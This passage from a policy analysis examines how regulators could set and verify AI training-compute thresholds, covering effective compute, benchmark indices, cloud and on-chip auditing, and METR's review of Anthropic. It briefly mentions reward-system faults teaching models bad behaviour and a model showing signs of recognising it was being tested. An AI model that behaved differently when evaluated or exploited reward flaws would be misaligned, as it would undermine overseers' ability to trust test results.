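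The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller pre-trained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous because faults in the reward system can teach bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested. The objection is also weaker against a legal threshold that only requires reports and safety tests, since companies would have less reason to redesign their training to avoid it. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend a pause in pre-training looking for more efficient methods.

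### A combined benchmark index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the closest thing so far to the basket that Heim and Koessler wanted. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. The model predicts each score as follows:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each AI model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope reflects how widely the difficulty of the benchmark's questions varies. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the predicted score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Because the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap, the method can compare two AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

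An index like this needs no reference method and no estimate of compute. It also includes the effects of post-training, which is why Kaplan would include it in a set of measures for pacing development. But it reduces ability to a single number, and Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe ability. Claude models did better than the method predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A model that is unusually good at something dangerous could therefore have an ordinary overall score.

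Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the index to IQ. The assumptions behind the scale determine the size of each step, so a 15-point rise need not mean the same thing at different levels. This is a serious problem for converting scores into an efficiency multiplier, but it matters less for a legal threshold, which only requires the scores to put models in the right order.

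Even the order of models is uncertain near a threshold. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is about as wide as the gap between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's best internal model of November 2026 on Anthropic's version of the index. The scores are also fitted together from all the data, so new results for other models can change a company's score when its own model has not changed. A regulator could fix the benchmarks and the calculation for a year at a time, but leading models would soon get nearly everything right on some of the tests.

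### Lowering the threshold for everyone

A regulator can also keep counting raw operations and change the threshold, as Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act provides. This requires no private data about a company's methods, but the regulator still needs an estimate of progress. To keep pace over two years, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^25 if the halving time is 8 months, or to 2.8 × 10^24 if efficiency grows sixfold a year. The regulator can settle on an estimate once, in public, so that every company knows the threshold before it starts training.

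Lowering the compute threshold works less well when developers differ in efficiency. Suppose one company trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP using methods four times as efficient as the reference method, and another trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP using the reference method. The first model has 1.6 × 10^25 effective FLOP and is more capable. Lowering the EU threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP would cover only the second. To cover the first, the Commission would have to set the threshold below 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would also cover many weaker models.

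Whether the threshold should fall at all depends partly on its aim. If the aim is to cover every model with a certain level of ability, better methods are a reason to lower it. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a standard that moves with the frontier, so the threshold should rise if leading developers use much more compute. They add that society may get better at dealing with a given ability, so the pace of algorithmic progress is only an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall. Article 51(3) also lists more efficient hardware as a reason to change the threshold. They suspect this is a misunderstanding, because cheaper operations bring more companies over the threshold without making a training run of a given size more dangerous.

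In the United States, the dispute is over whether to adopt 10^25 at all. Anthropic has called for a threshold at that level for large developers since June 2026, according to 机器之心. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Politico obtained the company's confidential draft of a federal safety bill in October, and that a spokesperson described it as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, replied that some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, he added that compliance costs could give rich laboratories an advantage over smaller developers,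 and that 10^25 was about a hundredth of the compute of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the second point. If most Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, they exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, and a threshold of 10^26 would not cover them. Sacks's concern about smaller companies is harder to dismiss, because chips get cheaper and more startups will be able to afford a training run of 10^25 operations. Lawmakers could address much of this concern without raising the threshold by adding a revenue test like the one California uses for its strictest duties.

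## What an outside regulator can check

Governments that set compute thresholds have so far relied largely on developers' own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all done so, and that none had an independent technical way to check the reported totals.

A regulator might want to confirm a company's declared compute total or find large undeclared training runs. If the law counted effective compute, the regulator would also have to confirm the efficiency multiplier. Several methods exist for checking totals and finding undeclared runs, although some are years from use. Checking a multiplier requires much more private information and usually a training run that nobody has carried out.

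### Checking a declared total

The easiest check for a regulator is to compare a company's own figures with one another. Erben and colleagues would require a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate for every model, and would treat a more than tenfold gap between them as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by about a factor of two, so a fourfold or fivefold gap would be unusual but only weak evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could then ask for the inputs, such as the number of chips, the running time and the size of the model. Providers already have to document their models' design, training time and computing resources, and Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand that documentation. Erben and colleagues therefore consider this check highly feasible.

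A regulator could also estimate GPU-hours from electricity records and compare the result with the reported figure. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so the 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B correspond to at most 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. The estimate would be rough because the regulator would first have to subtract the electricity used for cooling and other equipment.

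However, the company supplies all these figures. If it falsified them consistently, they would still match, and Erben and colleagues accept that comparing reports cannot expose such fraud. For direct proof, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

Cloud companies are a more independent source, and they already keep records of their customers' computing for billing and performance monitoring. The regulator would first use these records to identify the type of work. If a customer used tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network for weeks, it probably did a large training run. The regulator would then make its own hardware-based estimate with an assumed utilisation, or a more precise one from data traffic between the chips. Either estimate is only an upper limit on the size of a run, since the customer may have used some of the time for other work.

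Software can help with the first step. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work.

Cloud records are less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google. The EU also has a jurisdiction problem, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. The Commission would need help from other governments or would have to enforce EU law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to prove compliance. This would help honest developers clear themselves, but it wouldn't expose a dishonest developer that chose not to request its records.

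### Finding undeclared runs

If a company reports nothing, the regulator has no figures to compare and has to start by working out who could have trained a large model. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify any customer who rents more than a set amount of compute, much as banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. The now-revoked Executive Order 14110 required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers training highly capable models. The main weakness is that a customer can split the work across several providers or countries, and then no single provider sees all of it.

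A register of large computing clusters would also cover companies that own their chips. Regulators could compile it from public announcements, compulsory disclosures and chip sellers' records, and look for missing sites with satellite images or energy data. The same executive order set the cut-off for reporting clusters at 10^20 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. The EU would need a much lower cut-off, because a cluster a tenth of that size, running at 40% utilisation, would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. Even a complete register would only show who could train a large model.

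Employees can know what a company has actually done. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches, and Erben and colleagues recommend secure channels for staff at both developers and cloud companies. Whistleblowing is one of the few methods available now that could expose a company whose false records are consistent with each other. It depends on someone coming forward, so a regulator can't treat a lack of reports as proof of compliance.

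### Logs kept on the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system that would rely less on what companies report. At random times, software built into each chip would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory. The company would keep the copy, and the chip or a trusted server would keep a hash, a short code calculated from the copy. If anyone altered the copy, it would no longer match the hash.

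The company would also keep a transcript of the training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would take hashes from a random sample of chips and work with the company to check that repeating the training described in the transcript would produce the recorded model. Cryptographic methods would keep the model and data confidential. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

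The number of inspections is manageable for large runs. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100 chips secretly carries out a 30-day run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Even at full speed, the run needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the company's stock. If each chip saves a copy once every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will hold at least one by the end. A randomly chosen chip from the company's stock then has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, and inspecting about 63 chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding some. Shavit puts the annual total at 771 inspections. For a run of 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP, the total rises to about 2,980, so lowering the threshold as methods improve would require more inspections.

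The 90% figure applies only to runs of at least twice the limit the inspectors test for, because a copy made before a run reaches the limit could also come from a run that stopped in time. A regulator could instead test for half the legal limit, but this would need about twice as many inspections.

Several parts of the system do not exist yet. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and researchers have no method of checking transcripts that is proven to catch someone determined to cheat. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to identify which jobs it should log.

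Ansari sorted 20 hardware measures by how ready they are for use. Governments could already use cloud records, physical inspections and coarse power monitoring. Customer identification and chip registers need more engineering but no fundamental research. Tamper-resistant counters that add up a chip's operations, and proofs of training like Shavit's, still need research and development. H100 chips already count their operations, but NVIDIA designed those counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against a hostile owner.

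Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop measures built into the chip, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the work had begun when Ansari wrote in April 2026, it would finish in late 2031 at the earliest. The ratings are Ansari's own reading of the literature, and other experts disagree widely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that estimates for hardware checks between rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A domestic regulator has an easier job than a treaty inspector, since it can enter premises and punish companies that refuse to cooperate.

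### Audited accounts of GPU-hours

An audit could start sooner because it needs no new chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed one in November to check whether AI companies were moving compute away from making their models more capable. A company would log every job on its chips, with the GPU-hours, the chip type, the person or account responsible and, for research, the code and data. It would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify.

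Dean and Larsen think the basic version would fail if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6% even then. No company has yet tested that figure. It also does not mean that an auditor could measure training compute to within 6%, because GPU-hours cover only the number of chips and the running time. The auditor would still need the utilisation and the number format. The accounts also sort work by purpose, but a legal threshold requires every operation to be assigned to a particular model.

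However, the accounts would include the experiments that the Commission leaves out of its count. An auditor could see how much compute a company had used to look for better methods, but not how much compute those methods saved.

### Inferring compute from performance

Regulators could also estimate a model's training compute from how well it performs. Scaling laws predict loss from training compute, and researchers have used loss to predict benchmark scores. Erben and colleagues propose reversing these steps. A regulator would test the model, estimate how much compute a model with that score normally needs, and compare the estimate with the company's declaration. The method requires no technical secrets and could help find undeclared training runs as well as false reports.

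But the score alone cannot show why a model is unusually good. Suppose a company declares 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and its model performs like a typical model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company may have hidden three quarters of its operations, or its methods may be four times as efficient as usual. Raw compute times the efficiency multiplier is the same in both cases, so the regulator needs separate evidence of either the raw compute or the multiplier.

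Out-of-date comparisons could also cast suspicion on honest companies. If the regulator's data were a year old, a developer with average methods would appear to have used 2.8 to 6 times its true compute, at the rates of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated in their two studies. Erben and colleagues sensibly would use an unusual score only as a reason to investigate further. But the method would produce the most false alarms among companies with the best algorithms, which have the most to lose from an investigation of their methods.

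### What an efficiency multiplier would require

To check a company's claim that its methods are four times as efficient as the baseline, an inspector would have to repeat or review the comparison behind it. The inspector would need to know both the company's methods and the baseline well enough to tell whether the comparison was fair. The table shows how much more this requires than checking the other measures.

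| Measure | What the inspector needs | Who else could supply it | What a competitor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-based count | Number and type of chips, running time, utilisation, number format | Cloud companies and chip sellers, in part | The scale of the run |
| Architecture-based count | Active parameters, tokens, passes through the data | Usually nobody | Model size and amount of data |
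| Capability score | Access to the model, with suitable tools and settings | Independent testers, once they have access | The strength of an unreleased model |
| Efficiency multiplier | A verified raw count, architecture, data, training method, test results and comparison runs at scale | Nobody, unless the regulator trains the comparison models | Which methods work and how much compute they save |

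Developers have good reason to guard the information in the last row. A method that cuts the compute needed by three quarters is worth about as much as quadrupling the number of chips, and a competitor that learned the method would get the benefit without paying for the research.

Even Shavit's system would not verify the multiplier, because its transcripts could prove which data and settings a company used but not how much compute the reference method would have needed.

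A regulator could work out a model's effective compute from its performance alone, without knowing the raw compute or how the company trained the model. It would need a reliable curve of the reference method's performance against compute, on which it could look up the model's test result. Producing that curve would mean either training models with the reference method at frontier scale or extrapolating from small ones. Erben and colleagues call experiments on algorithmic efficiency prohibitively expensive and ask whether regulators should have their own resources for a few targeted studies. In practice, a rule based on this method would test capability and then convert the result into effective compute, and the conversion would be uncertain.

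Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request documents. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and request only data that are strictly necessary.

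These powers would let inspectors examine a model's design and test the model confidentially. They do not clearly let the Commission order a company to train a comparison model. A company could also object that its efficiency experiments are not strictly necessary for checking a threshold set in raw operations, so a law based on effective compute should explicitly grant access to those experiments.

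Confidential computing could keep both a developer's model and an evaluator's test questions secret. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes it, the two sides agree on a test program and run it on the private model with the private questions, and each side learns only the result. This would not make the comparison runs cheaper.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic shows what evidence outsiders can get with a company's consent. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before, and how much of the difference was due to AI helping with the research. Answering this required much of the same evidence as measuring effective compute would. According to METR's list, quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided measurements of pretraining and reinforcement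 learning, training compute, benchmark scores for internal models and interviews with staff.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's access lasted from 12 August to 29 October. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Only the investigation revealed that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it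 plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. If a law set a limit at exactly two, a difference this small could decide whether a duty applied.

METR's estimate was imprecise even with access to private data. In its main analysis, Anthropic's benchmark index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks was distributed, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions of the analysis fitted the data about equally well. A legal multiplier would be harder to measure, because it would have to compare different companies against a common baseline, while METR compared one company with its own past.

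METR could freely publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers progress faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check it, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

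A regulator would have stronger powers than METR, because a company could not lawfully refuse a valid request. The regulator could base a decision on confidential evidence, and the company could challenge that decision because it would already have the evidence. Competitors and the public, like METR's readers, could not see it. If the regulator gave one developer a multiplier of 4 and its rival a multiplier of 8, the rival could not check the lower figure or tell whether the regulator had treated them equally.
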